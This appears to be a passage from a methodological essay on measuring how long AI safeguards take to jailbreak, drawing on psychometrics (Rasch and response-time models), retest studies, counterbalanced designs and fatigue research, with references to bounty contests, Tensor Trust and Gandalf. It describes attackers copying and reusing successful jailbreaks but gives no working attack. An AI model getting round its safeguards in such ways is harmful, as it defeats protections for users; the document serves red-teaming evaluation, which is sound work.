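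Players may also share answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020) points out that an unusually fast solve can be a sign of a shared flag or a flawed challenge. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a stricter check, used in a contest where people worked with language models. Teams had to submit their conversation logs, code and a written explanation, and the researchers excluded correct flags that arrived without the intermediate steps. This check is less useful for jailbreaks, because someone who copies a method and runs it produces a genuine log of a successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a copied attack with one word changed would still have counted as new.

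Prizes affect who takes part and what they spend their time on. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, compared with $139 an hour for the hired experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A professional would have had little reason to enter without a good chance at the top reward. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, first place received $8,000 and seventh place $250. The contest also rewarded shorter attacks, so participants had a reason to keep refining an attack that already worked, and the time they spent doing so isn't part of the time to break the system.

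### What contests can still show

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2019) argue in *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* that capture-the-flag contests are not sufficient for measuring human performance, cognition or psychology. Organisers rarely design these contests to measure the participants. The researchers recommend large controlled experiments instead, such as their own Tularosa study.

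This argument seems right for comparing the strength of two systems. The PromptGuard results show that a contest can even produce a result in the wrong direction. More participants would not have fixed that, since a larger sample makes a biased comparison more precise without removing the bias.

Contests are well suited to showing that a break exists. One confirmed universal jailbreak in the Anthropic demonstration proved that the system could be broken, regardless of who found it or how long it took. A large and varied crowd is also more likely than a small team to find an unexpected method. Contests also show how widely attackers differ, which an evaluator needs to know before deciding how many people to hire for an experiment.

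Organizers can build a randomized experiment into a contest with a little planning. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different set of pseudonyms for the 13 models, listed them alphabetically and preselected the first, so the first model each participant saw was effectively random. Comparing participants by that first model, including those who switched away from it or gave up, would avoid the bias from self-chosen targets. Each model would have only about 36 people, but splitting the same participants between one old system and one new one would have put 232 in each group, far more than in any of the controlled AI comparisons.

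## Separating attacker skill from target difficulty with psychometric models

Like contest organisers, exam boards get raw scores that reflect both a candidate's ability and the exam's difficulty. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychometrics (the science of mental measurement), separates the two using data on which candidates answered which questions correctly. In red-teaming, attackers would be the candidates and targets the questions.

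### The Rasch model

The simplest of these models is the one-parameter or Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each attacker a skill *θ* and each target a difficulty *b*:

log-odds of success = *θ* − *b*

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. An attacker whose skill equals the target's difficulty succeeds half the time. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which applies the model to AI coding agents, notes that standardised tests such as the American SAT have used item response theory to measure ability.

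Suppose Ana attacks an old system in a series of timed sessions and succeeds in 80% of them, while Ben attacks the new system and succeeds in 20%. Their odds of success are 4 and 0.25. This 16-fold difference could arise because the new system is 16 times as hard, or equally well because the two systems are equally strong and Ben is a much weaker attacker. To find out, the evaluator asks Ben to attack the old system too.

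| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% (odds 4) | No attack; the model predicts 50% (odds 1) |
| Ben | 50% (odds 1) | 20% (odds 0.25) |

On the old system, Ana's odds of success are four times Ben's, so their skills differ by 1.39, the natural log of 4. Ben's odds are also four times as high on the old system as on the new one, so the systems' difficulties differ by 1.39 too. Ben's lower skill therefore accounts for half of the apparent gap on the log scale.

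This works only because Ben attacked both systems. Other attackers and targets can also link the systems indirectly, but if no chain of shared attackers and targets connects two groups, the model cannot compare them. The estimates also need plenty of data. With 20 sessions in each cell, the fourfold difference between the systems has a 95% interval of about 1 to 16.

If every attacker attempts every target, the Rasch model ranks attackers in the same order as their success rates. *CWE-bench* (2026) illustrates this with AI agents that each tried 250 security tasks four times. But the model also put agents and tasks on a common scale, which showed that even the strongest agent had less than a 50% chance of solving 66 of the tasks. The model is more useful when players choose their own targets. In the contest where the PromptGuard filter seemed to help attackers, the model could have corrected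 for better players choosing the defended version, if enough people had tried both versions.

Under the Rasch model, attacker skill cancels out when many people attempt two systems once each. Suppose 40 people each attempt an old system and a new one. Twelve break both, eight break neither, 16 break only the old one and four break only the new one. The ratio of 16 to 4 gives an estimate that each attacker's odds of breaking the old system are four times their odds of breaking the new one, however much the attackers differ in skill. The 20 people who broke both or neither don't affect this estimate.

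Statisticians call this approach conditional maximum likelihood. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) uses it because estimating each person's skill jointly with the difficulties gives inconsistent results, since each extra person adds an unknown. For these 40 attackers, joint estimation would give a factor of 16 instead of 4.

### A model for times

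The Rasch model describes whether attackers succeed, not how long they take. van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, derives a model for time from the ordinary definition of speed as work divided by time. One candidate takes 9 seconds to add two numbers, and another takes 13 seconds to add four. The second candidate took longer but may have worked faster, because there was more to add. On a log scale, the model is:

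log *T* = *β* − *τ* + *ε*

*T* is the time a person spends on an item. *β* is the item's time intensity, or the amount of work it requires, and *τ* is the person's speed. *ε* is normally distributed random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1/*α*. A larger *α* means times on the item reflect differences in speed more reliably.

For example, let *β* be the log of 120 minutes. An attacker with speed 0 has a median time of 120 minutes, and one with speed 0.69 has a median of 60. About two-thirds of the slower attacker's times fall between 44 and 326 minutes if *α* is 1, and between 73 and 198 minutes if *α* is 2.

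This is the earlier one-line model of time-to-break without the terms for learning and fatigue. *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2005) assumes that each person works at a constant speed, which rules out learning, fatigue and changes of strategy. The assumption is reasonable for many exams. On an accountancy exam with questions in random order, warming up added at most 1.3 seconds on average to questions that took about a minute. The assumption is much less plausible for an attack that lasts hours or days, because people may spend most of that time learning how the target works.

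### Speed is not ability

In these models, ability determines the chance of a correct answer and speed determines the time taken. A person can usually make fewer mistakes by working more slowly. Van der Linden stresses that this trade-off exists within a person, so researchers can only demonstrate it by making the same person speed up or slow down, not by comparing quick people with slow people.

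Ability and speed can correlate positively or negatively across people. In the applications that van der Linden reviews, the correlation ranges from −0.65 on a test about the natural world to 0.30 on the accountancy exam. One possible reason is that more able candidates manage their time better, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down when it is generous. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) simulates correlations of both −0.40 and 0.40 because both signs occur in real data.

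Red-teamers probably differ in the same way. One may run through known jailbreaks in 20 minutes and then give up, while another studies the target for a day. The first would break a weak old system sooner, but only the second might ever break the new one. Changing the time limit or the payment rules could also move the same person from one approach to the other, which may change their effective skill.

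The 2005 framework has two levels. The first contains a model for success and the lognormal model for time. The second describes how ability and speed are related across people, and how difficulty and time intensity are related across items. The framework can explain some misleading patterns. On one computerised test that gave abler candidates harder questions, van der Linden found that they spent longer overall because the harder questions took more time, although ability and speed were unrelated. A red team that assigns its hardest targets to its best people will likewise find that those people have some of the longest times.

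An exam candidate's clock stops at any answer, right or wrong, whereas a red-teamer who fails keeps trying until something works or time runs out. Roskam's 1987 model, which van der Linden criticises as a model of exams, may therefore suit attacks better. It adds the log of the time spent to the Rasch formula, so the odds of success rise in proportion to time. Under this model, an attacker with a 50% chance of success in 10 hours has an 80% chance in 40, and everyone succeeds eventually. In Wang and Hanson's 2005 model, the chance of success levels off at a limit that depends on ability. If their model is closer to the truth, a safeguard could keep some attackers out for good, and its effect on them could not be expressed as a time-to-break.

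### Recent joint models

Several newer models relax the assumption of constant speed. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) gives each person a change-point, after which their times become shorter or longer. A red-teamer's change-point could be when they discovered a useful trick or became tired. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (2024) examines how ability and speed vary together within one person's test. The software described in *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* can let speed change from item to item and accepts data in which different people faced different items. These models need a series of timed results from each person, but most red-teaming exercises produce only one or two.

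Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, model a person answering a question as accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold for a right or a wrong answer. The gap between ability and difficulty determines which way the evidence tends to move, and each question has its own threshold, so two equally difficult questions can take different amounts of time. On mathematics data from PISA 2018, an international school assessment, the model predicted withheld answers nearly as accurately as van der Linden's framework. In simulations, lowering the threshold harmed the ability estimates more than halving the test length did. If something similar holds for attackers, a few careful attempts may reveal more about their skill than many hurried ones.

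### How examiners compare one year with the next

Examiners cannot reuse last year's exam, because candidates could learn the answers. They can carry over some of the questions and use these common questions to put both years on one scale, a procedure called equating. Suppose last year's candidates answered 60% of the common questions correctly and 60% of the rest. This year's candidates get 75% of the common questions right and 60% of the new ones. The odds of a correct answer on the common questions have doubled, from 1.5 to 3, so this year's candidates are better. With half the odds, last year's candidates would have got only about 43% of the new questions right, so the new questions are harder than the ones they replaced, even though each year's candidates got 60% of their own set right.

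The same arithmetic works for times if an anchor target replaces the common questions. For example, last year's team took 5 hours to break the anchor and 10 hours to break the old system, while this year's team took 2.5 hours on the anchor and 15 on the new system. The new system took 1.5 times as long to break as the old one, but this year's team was twice as fast on the anchor, so last year's team would have needed about 30 hours on the new system. The new system is therefore three times as hard to break.

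Equating fails if the common items become easier for a reason other than ability, such as a leak. If this year's team remembers a working attack on the anchor and breaks it in 15 minutes, the team seems 20 times as fast as last year's, and the new system seems 30 times as hard as the old one. Examiners can catch this by using many common questions, because a leaked question gets easier while the others don't. *Examining Exams* describes tests of whether questions work the same way for different groups. An evaluator with only one anchor can't run such a check.

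### Where red-teaming violates the assumptions

The Rasch model gives each attacker a single skill level, so it assumes that the gap in difficulty between two targets is the same for everyone. In the example, the model predicts that Ana will succeed in half of her sessions against the new system. If she succeeds in 80% because she specialises in the kind of classifier it uses, then the two systems are equally hard for Ana, but Ben's odds of success differ by a factor of four between them. The evaluator can only discover this by having Ana attack the new system too.

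Attackers seem likely to specialise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treated 192 language models as test-takers on eight safety benchmarks. A single trait explained 47% of the differences between models, while three traits (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm) explained 77%. The study measured models rather than attackers, but if defences vary along several dimensions, the skills needed to defeat them probably do too.

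The Rasch model also assumes that all items separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply, an assumption that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected on all eight benchmarks. The assumption is also doubtful for targets, because skill probably matters much less when a published jailbreak works than when attackers need a new one. The two-parameter model allows for this difference by multiplying *θ* − *b* by a discrimination parameter for each target, so the gap between two systems depends on who is attacking.

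Discrimination is hard to estimate from small samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. On one benchmark, the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second. Adding mild prior assumptions raised this to 68%. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) found that more complex models did no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few test-takers. Controlled red-teaming comparisons usually have two to five targets and at most a few dozen attackers, so evaluators may have to use the Rasch model even when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

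A successful attack also changes later attempts, because its victim can reuse it. Item response models don't account for this, since they treat attempts as independent once skill and difficulty are known. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured reuse in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack each other's accounts, which are guarded by a language model. Players can read every attack made on their own account. Within a week, they reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their defences, but only 0.03% of similar attacks circulating at the time that had not reached them. In 23.2% of the successful hijacks analysed, the attacker had been attacked with the same text before first using it.

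A Rasch model of this game would count copying as skill, and it would overstate its precision because the 415,644 attacks on other players contain many repeats. The targets also changed. When the owner of a broken account returned within a week, the defence changed in 78% of cases. Developers similarly patch systems between rounds of testing, and each patched version needs its own difficulty estimate.

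Even when the model fits, its estimates of difficulty and ability can reflect other factors. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that estimated difficulty may partly reflect strict grading or unfamiliarity, and estimated ability may partly reflect the quality of the test-taker's tools. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, note that the estimates may also change when the pool of test-takers or problems changes.

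### Has anyone fitted these models to attackers?

No published study seems to have fitted an item response model to capture-the-flag players or jailbreak contestants. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes two standard ways of rating a hacking challenge, by its author's judgement and by the results of people who try it. The number of people who solve a challenge depends on both its difficulty and the skill of those who try it, and a Rasch model could separate the two.

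Researchers have applied the models to questions that people wrote to fool AI systems, but they estimated the skill of those who answered the questions, not those who wrote them. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) had eight human teams and four AI systems answer 184 questions, so each question's difficulty estimate rests on at most 12 sets of answers. The writers' skill evidently mattered, since 57% of the questions by trivia experts were acceptable, compared with 38% of those by college students. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,839 answers from 172 people, or about 11 each, and fitted the two-parameter model to these and to answers from ten AI models.

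*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) is the closest work on human red-teamers. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, and every prompt went to all four target models. About 62% of the responses from the weakest model were harmful, compared with about 11% from the strongest. The statistical model included terms for the target, the type of prompt, the individual prompt and the person rating the response. This is close to a Rasch model in which prompts take the place of attackers, and it compares the targets fairly because all four received the same prompts. But the statistical model has no term for the red-teamer, and nobody adapted a prompt after seeing it fail, so the study can't measure how skilled anyone was at breaking a particular target.

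Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model to reach the next level, might be a better source of data. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports more than a million players and over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Many players face several defences, which provides the overlap that the Rasch model needs. Players have had more practice by the time they reach later levels, which makes it hard to separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of those levels. But the game presents some levels in random order, and those would make a good first test.

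### Simpler measures of skill

Most evaluators record experience instead. Sharma and colleagues asked applicants to Anthropic's bounty programme whether they were new to jailbreaking, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bug-bounty hunters. *Battle Ground* (2023) classed ten capture-the-flag players as beginners (up to one year's experience), intermediate (one to three years) or advanced (more than three years). Experience has some value as a predictor. Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which more experienced hackers worked more efficiently. But years of experience is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish someone who plays every day from someone who enters one contest a year.

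Švábenský and Vykopal (2017), in *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games*, compared two other measures. Before a hacking game, 47 students and professionals rated their expertise with three tools and took a five-question quiz. They also rated how certain they were of each answer, which gave a second quiz score.

| Predictor | Variation in game score explained | Variation in levels finished explained |
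|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Under 7%, not significant | Under 7%, not significant |
| Quiz | 17% | 14% |
| Quiz with certainty ratings | 31% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that a well-designed quiz accurately predicts performance, which seems too strong. Even the best version left more than two-thirds of the variation in scores unexplained. The result also did not hold in a second game with 20 players and a different quiz. Most of those players got at least three of the four questions right, so the quiz could hardly distinguish between them. A quiz for expert red-teamers would have the same problem unless its questions were very hard.

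Švábenský and Vykopal report that other researchers tried to balance teams using self-reported skills and ended up with unequal teams, because the reports were often inaccurate. Quizzes can measure knowledge well. Poulsen, Herman and colleagues, for instance, used item response theory to validate a test of cybersecurity concepts for students. But knowing concepts isn't the same as being skilled at attacking, and the reasoning tests in the Tularosa study did not distinguish professionals from students.

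A timed attack on a practice target is closer to what the evaluator wants to measure. In the HackerOne contest, players who had solved all ten other challenges were far more likely to solve the last one. But a single timed attack is a weak test of skill. Suppose one standard deviation in attackers' typical times, on the log scale, is a factor of two, and each attacker has a constant break rate. One practice time would then correlate at only about 0.5 with the attacker's true speed, because luck accounts for more than three-quarters of the variation in times. Averaging the log times over five different practice targets would raise the correlation to nearly 0.8. Five short practice attacks should therefore be much more informative than one, as long as the targets are different enough that breaking the first doesn't reveal how to break the others.

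## How much people speed up with practice: retest and usability studies

A series of practice attacks both measures and improves the attackers' skill. Psychologists have the same problem when they give someone an ability test twice, and have measured the gain in hundreds of studies. Most of the tests take minutes, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over directly to attacks that take hours. But the studies cover far more people than any red-teaming experiment, and they show what makes practice effects larger or smaller.

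### Gains from taking a test again

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of 134,436 people and found that scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations on retesting. That gain takes someone from the middle of the original group to about the 60th percentile, or adds about four points on an IQ scale. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) found similar gains in 122 studies of 153,185 people, with no further improvement after the third test.

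Those figures are for scores, but red-teaming comparisons usually need times. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) analysed 36 studies of simple timed tasks, such as joining numbered circles in order. Compared with their first attempt, people were faster by 0.24 standard deviations on the second, 0.37 on the third and 0.50 on the fourth.

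Converting these gains into percentages requires knowing how much people's times vary. In *The Polish Academic Version of the MATRICS Consensus Cognitive Battery (MCCB)*, 61 people took an average of 40.6 seconds (standard deviation 16.8) to join the circles the first time and 34.8 seconds the second time, a drop of 0.35 standard deviations, or 14%. With the same initial average and standard deviation, gains of 0.24, 0.37 and 0.50 standard deviations would cut times by about 10%, 15% and 21%.

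A 10% practice effect is small compared with the changes developers report. It would turn a true doubling of the time into a measured ratio of 1.8.

Some gains are much larger than average. In the response-time studies, people improved by 0.27 standard deviations on the second test in tasks that required choosing, comparing or holding back a response, compared with 0.11 for simple reactions. Even the harder tasks were far simpler than attacking a computer system, so attackers could gain more. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times and found that scores rose by about 10 IQ points each time, more than twice the average in the meta-analyses. Memory improved most and creativity least. Practice may therefore help more with attacks that rely on remembering what worked before than with those that require a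 new idea, though creativity tests are a poor measure of the ability to invent a jailbreak.

### What makes the gain larger or smaller

*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews several meta-analyses of retesting and test preparation. The table gives the average score gains.

| Experience before the test | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
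| The same test | 0.37 to 0.42 |
| A different test of equal difficulty | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| Practice on sample questions | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Coaching, with instruction and feedback | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| An introduction to how the test works | Negligible |

Using a different test removes roughly two-fifths to half of the gain. But if the new questions differ only superficially, the gain is often almost as large as with the same test. Rewording the forbidden requests between rounds is a superficial change, because a method that worked on the old wording will probably work on the new.

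Coaching usually includes practice, and Sommer and Arendasy attribute its small extra benefit over practice alone to feedback, instruction and better pacing. A red team that sees how a grader scored its attempts and discusses them before the next round is more like a coached group than one that only repeats a test.

Scharfen and colleagues estimate that waiting a year before the second test reduces the gain in speed by only 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth of the total. At that rate the gain would take about five years to disappear. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) gives estimates of about two to thirteen years for gains in test scores to disappear. A developer who brings the same team back after six months can therefore expect most of the practice effect to remain.

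The evidence on repeated tests is less consistent. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) found that 4,726 applicants for law enforcement jobs improved on their second and third attempts at identical tests. Working-memory scores rose until the fourth test. Response times were still falling at that point, although few studies tested people four times. Times may keep improving after scores stop because someone who already gets every answer right can still get faster. So a team whose success rate has levelled off may still be speeding up.

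Sommer and Arendasy also discuss a theory that when a question is fairly easy for people, they have enough attention left to notice which strategies work best, and they gradually choose better ones. Tests that keep every question difficult for each person produce smaller gains on retesting, which supports the theory. If attackers learn the same way, they may improve more by practising on a weak old system than on a strong new one. The students who attacked clear and obfuscated programs showed a similar pattern, although the evidence was borderline.

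The theory also implies that more capable people gain more, because they find more questions easy. Meta-analyses support this for ordinary tests, but Pallentin and colleagues found no relationship between initial ability and overall improvement. It is therefore unclear whether a strong red team would show a larger practice effect than a weak one.

### The shape of a practice curve

The traditional formula for practice is a power law:

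T(*n*) = *a* · *n*^(−*b*)

Here T(*n*) is the time on attempt *n*, *a* is the time on the first attempt, and *b* determines how quickly people improve. Each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by the same percentage. The main alternative is an exponential formula:

T(*n*) = *c* + *d* · e^(−*rn*)

In this formula, *c* is the fastest time a person can reach, *d* sets how much time practice can save, and *r* is the rate of learning. Each attempt removes the same share of the time that practice can still save.

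In *Practice effects in healthy adults* (2010), thirty-six people did a visual-scanning task in five sessions over three months. The table shows their average times in seconds as a worked example, with approximate fits of both formulas. The power law uses *a* = 2.38 and *b* = 0.21, and the exponential uses *c* = 1.62, *d* = 1.35 and *r* = 0.545.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
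| Measured | 2.40 | 2.04 | 1.91 | 1.78 | 1.71 | – |
| Power law | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Exponential | 2.40 | 2.07 | 1.88 | 1.77 | 1.71 | 1.62 |

Just over half of the total improvement came between the first and second sessions. The gain also lasted. A year after the study began, with only one more test in between, the average was 1.73 seconds.

Most of the gain comes early, so warm-up sessions can remove much of the bias from a comparison. Under the power law in the table, someone who attempts an old version in session 1 and an equally hard new one in session 2 takes 14% less time on the new one. With two warm-up sessions first, the attempts fall in sessions 3 and 4, and the difference shrinks to 6%. With nine, it is 2%. If the new version really took twice as long, the measured ratio of new to old time would be 1.73 with no warm-up, 1.88 with two sessions and 1.96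 with nine. The exponential formula gives almost the same result for two warm-up sessions.

The formulas give different predictions for long practice, and five sessions aren't enough to tell them apart. A group's average can also look like a power law even when no one in the group follows one. This can happen if everyone follows an exponential curve but some people learn faster than others, because everyone contributes to the early improvement and only the slow learners contribute to the later improvement.

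Heathcote and colleagues made this argument in 2000, after fitting curves to individuals' results in 17 data sets. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the same data with better statistical methods, and an exponential formula performed best in 15 of the 17 sets. For one person learning a motor task, the exponential formula predicted a typical time of 1.71 seconds after extensive practice, while the power law predicted an implausible 0.11 seconds.

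### When improvement comes late

In 13 of the 17 data sets, the best formula also included a delay, with slow improvement at first and faster improvement later. Evans and colleagues represent this with one extra number, *τ*:

T(*n*) = *c* + *d* · (*τ* + 1) / (*τ* + e^(*rn*))

When *τ* is zero, this is the ordinary exponential formula. When *τ* and *r* are both large, the time barely changes for several attempts and then drops sharply.

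This could happen to an attacker who discovers a better method after breaking several similar systems. With *c* = 1 hour, *d* = 9 hours, *r* = 1 and *τ* = 1,000, the attacker takes 10 hours on the first system, 9.8 on the third, 7.4 on the sixth and 2 on the ninth. A tester who used the first three as a warm-up would see almost no improvement and conclude that practice no longer mattered. If the old version came fourth and an equally strong new version came ninth, the new one would seem about a fifth as hard to break.

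Sudden improvements are common in at least one kind of task. Evans and colleagues also examined an experiment in which people checked sums such as F + 9 = O by counting through the alphabet. With practice, they began to remember the answers, and times dropped abruptly in 71% of the practice records. Some people later returned to counting on a few attempts, and even the delayed formula fit their times poorly. An attacker who finds a jailbreak that works only sometimes might have a similarly uneven record.

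### Timing the same users on two versions

Usability researchers often time people on an old and a new version of a product, much as developers do with red-teamers. They can have the same people use both versions or give each version to a separate group. MacKenzie, in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* (2013), generally prefers using the same people, because it takes fewer participants and a careful or reckless person tends to behave the same way on both versions.

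Having the same people use both designs can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, estimates that detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in completion rates takes about 50 people if each uses both designs, or 150 if they are split into two groups. For a 10-point difference, the numbers are 115 and 614. Few organisations could recruit even 150 expert red-teamers.

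The drawback is that people learn from the first version, so researchers counterbalance the order. With four versions, they can use ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Across these orders, each version appears once in every position and once directly after every other version. Researchers should assign equal numbers of people to each order.

Counterbalancing works when learning on A helps with B about as much as learning on B helps with A. When the transfer is unequal, MacKenzie calls it asymmetric skill transfer and suggests checking for it by comparing the groups that used different orders. If the groups differ significantly, counterbalancing has probably failed. This check is weak with a small red team, because differences in skill among the attackers can easily hide a difference between orders.

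MacKenzie recommends using separate groups if there is any sign that transfer might be asymmetric. Such signs are common in red-teaming. For example, attacks transferred mostly one way between Redwood's classifiers. An evaluator who followed this advice would have needed to recruit many more people to get an equally precise result.

In an example from MeasuringU, Budget's car-rental website scored much higher than Enterprise's on task measures and ratings when the same people used both sites. When separate groups used them, the scores were similar. The firm gives no figures and does not isolate an effect on time, but the example suggests that even a counterbalanced comparison can exaggerate a difference, because each person still sees both versions. A red-teamer who has just broken an old system in ten minutes might likewise give up on the new one sooner than someone who had never seen the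 old one.

Researchers also need to keep the procedure the same in every round. According to MeasuringU, they can compare average times across successive designs if people do the same tasks and think aloud each time. If red-teamers had to explain each step in only one of two rounds, researchers could mistake the effect of talking for a change in the system.

### Why usability researchers take logs

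Task times are usually skewed, because a few people take far longer than everyone else. If five people take 10, 12, 15, 20 and 90 minutes, their average is 29 minutes, although four of them finished in 20 or less. The median is 15 minutes. The geometric mean, which is the average of the logs of the times converted back to minutes, is 20 minutes.

In *Average task times in usability tests* (2010), Sauro and Lewis used large-sample data from 61 usability tasks to compare measures of typical task time by simulation. The geometric mean estimated the typical time in the wider population with 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median. It uses every participant's time but limits the influence of the slowest.

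Taking the log of completion times also suits practice data. Evans and colleagues point out that as people get faster, the spread of their times shrinks roughly in proportion. On a log scale the spread stays about the same, so a tester can compare early and late attempts fairly. But failed attacks have no completion time, so testers need another way to analyze them.

### Three kinds of gain

An attacker may do better on a second test because of familiarity with the procedure, greater general skill or target-specific learning. Familiarity includes knowing the interface, understanding the rules and feeling less nervous. General skill, unlike target-specific learning, also helps against new kinds of target.

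Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, found evidence that familiarity with a test affects early scores. They gave people a reasoning test seven times and measured their anxiety each time. Anxiety appeared to lower scores only in the first two sessions, and its effect was much weaker in the second, when scores rose the most. Scores kept rising until the fourth session, so anxiety can't explain all of the improvement. It may not explain most of the first gain either, since Sommer and Arendasy report that introductions to a test reduce anxiety but barely change scores.

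General ability seems to improve very little. Sommer and Arendasy conclude that gains from retesting and preparation stay within the narrow abilities that people practised. This suggests that one extra test session is unlikely to improve red-teamers' general attacking skill much, although years of training still could.

Target-specific learning can mean learning particular answers or learning a method. *Brief International Cognitive Assessment for MS (BICAMS)*, which sets standards for testing people with multiple sclerosis, gives examples of both. People who see the same list of words twice may remember the words. People asked to remember abstract figures may learn to name each one, and this method can still work when the figures change, much as a universal jailbreak can still work when the question changes.

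Small studies can make new questions look better at preventing practice effects than they are. In *Auto-Global Examination of Mental State (Auto-GEMS)*, 73 people retook the same online test after four weeks, and their average score rose from 78.5 to 80.7. Another 39 took a different version the second time. The researchers detected no practice effect in that group, but with so few people they could have missed a small one.

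The table shows how much of each gain the usual precautions are likely to remove. Testers warm up on an unrelated target because practising on the test system would also teach them about that system.

| Kind of gain | Warm-up | New tasks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the procedure | Most | Little | Some |
| General skill | Some of the early gain | None | Little |
| Target-specific learning | None | Memory of particular answers | Little if attackers keep notes |

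A delay between sessions is probably even less useful in red-teaming than in psychology. People forget test questions, but a red-teamer can save a working attack and use it unchanged a year later. They may also spend that year attacking other systems, which would make them faster.

Some medical researchers estimate the practice effect and correct for it. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, a study of patients after surgery, used different corrections at one, two and six months. The researchers applied the six-month correction to later tests as well, because they expected gains to level off. Nobody has good enough data on red-teamers to choose such corrections in advance. An anchor target could supply some of that data, as long as the attackers didn't reuse an old attack on it.

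### How far this applies to long attacks

Learning the interface and rules takes up a much smaller share of a long attack than of a short test. If an expert spends half an hour of a seven-hour attack on this, halving that time saves only 15 minutes, or less than 4% of the total. If the team already knows an attack that still works, the seven hours could fall to 10 minutes. For long attacks, an evaluator should therefore worry much more about what the team already knows about the target than about whether it has had a warm-up.

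Experienced red-teamers are also much further along the practice curve than most people in these studies. Under the power law fitted earlier, someone who has attacked 100 similar systems would be only 0.2% faster on the next. The exact figure isn't reliable for attacks, but it suggests that repetition alone is unlikely to explain a large improvement in an expert team. New techniques or tools are more likely explanations, and the gains from them need not follow a smooth curve. Newcomers, such as contractors hired for one project, would probably gain much more from a warm-up.

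The retest studies also measure improvement over many small problems, while finding a universal jailbreak may depend on one discovery. A developer's patch can make that discovery useless, whereas a good strategy for an ability test usually keeps working.

The hacking experiments with matched networks are the best evidence that practice effects can be small in longer tasks. They found at most small order effects, which agrees with the retest finding that people improve less when the questions change. But the hackers worked with new material each time. A red team that attacks an updated version of the same AI system sees much of the same material again, and the retest studies suggest that practice helps most in that case.

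## Fatigue, boredom and incentives

Practice usually makes a team faster the second time. But people also get tired, lose interest or stop trying hard, which slows them down. If this happens mainly on the new system, the developer will overestimate how much stronger that system is. The remedy depends on the cause, since a night's sleep helps someone who has worked all day but not someone whose pay gives them little reason to try.

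### How each cause changes a recorded time

| Cause | When it sets in | Likely effect on recorded times |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness within a session | After some hours of work | Longer for attacks late in the day |
| Exhaustion over weeks | During a long campaign | Longer for whichever system comes last |
| Boredom with a repetitive target | When attempts keep failing in the same way | Longer if the attacker drifts, missing if the attacker quits |
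| Weak incentives | From the start | Longer if the attacker coasts, missing if the attacker quits |

Quitting can make a demotivated team look fast. In the earlier example of stopping rules, attackers who broke a target once every five hours and gave up after ten averaged 3.4 hours per success. Suppose bored attackers work half as fast and give up after three hours. Only 26% succeed, but their successes average 1.4 hours, so the bored team looks more than twice as fast.

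Fatigue, boredom and low motivation often occur together. As people spend longer on a task, their motivation can fall while boredom and off-task use of phones and other media rise, according to research summarised in *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality*. But fatigue can also occur alone. In *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*, Bach, Brandstetter and colleagues found that 16 minutes of a demanding task, adjusted to each person's ability, left people tired and slowed their reactions without making them more bored or less motivated.

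### Declines in the laboratory and in exams

Attention can decline within minutes. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, showed 36 young adults a stream of photographs that faded into one another. For ten minutes, participants had to press a button for every city but not for the occasional mountain. They started with $18 and lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. Their accuracy still fell over the ten minutes.

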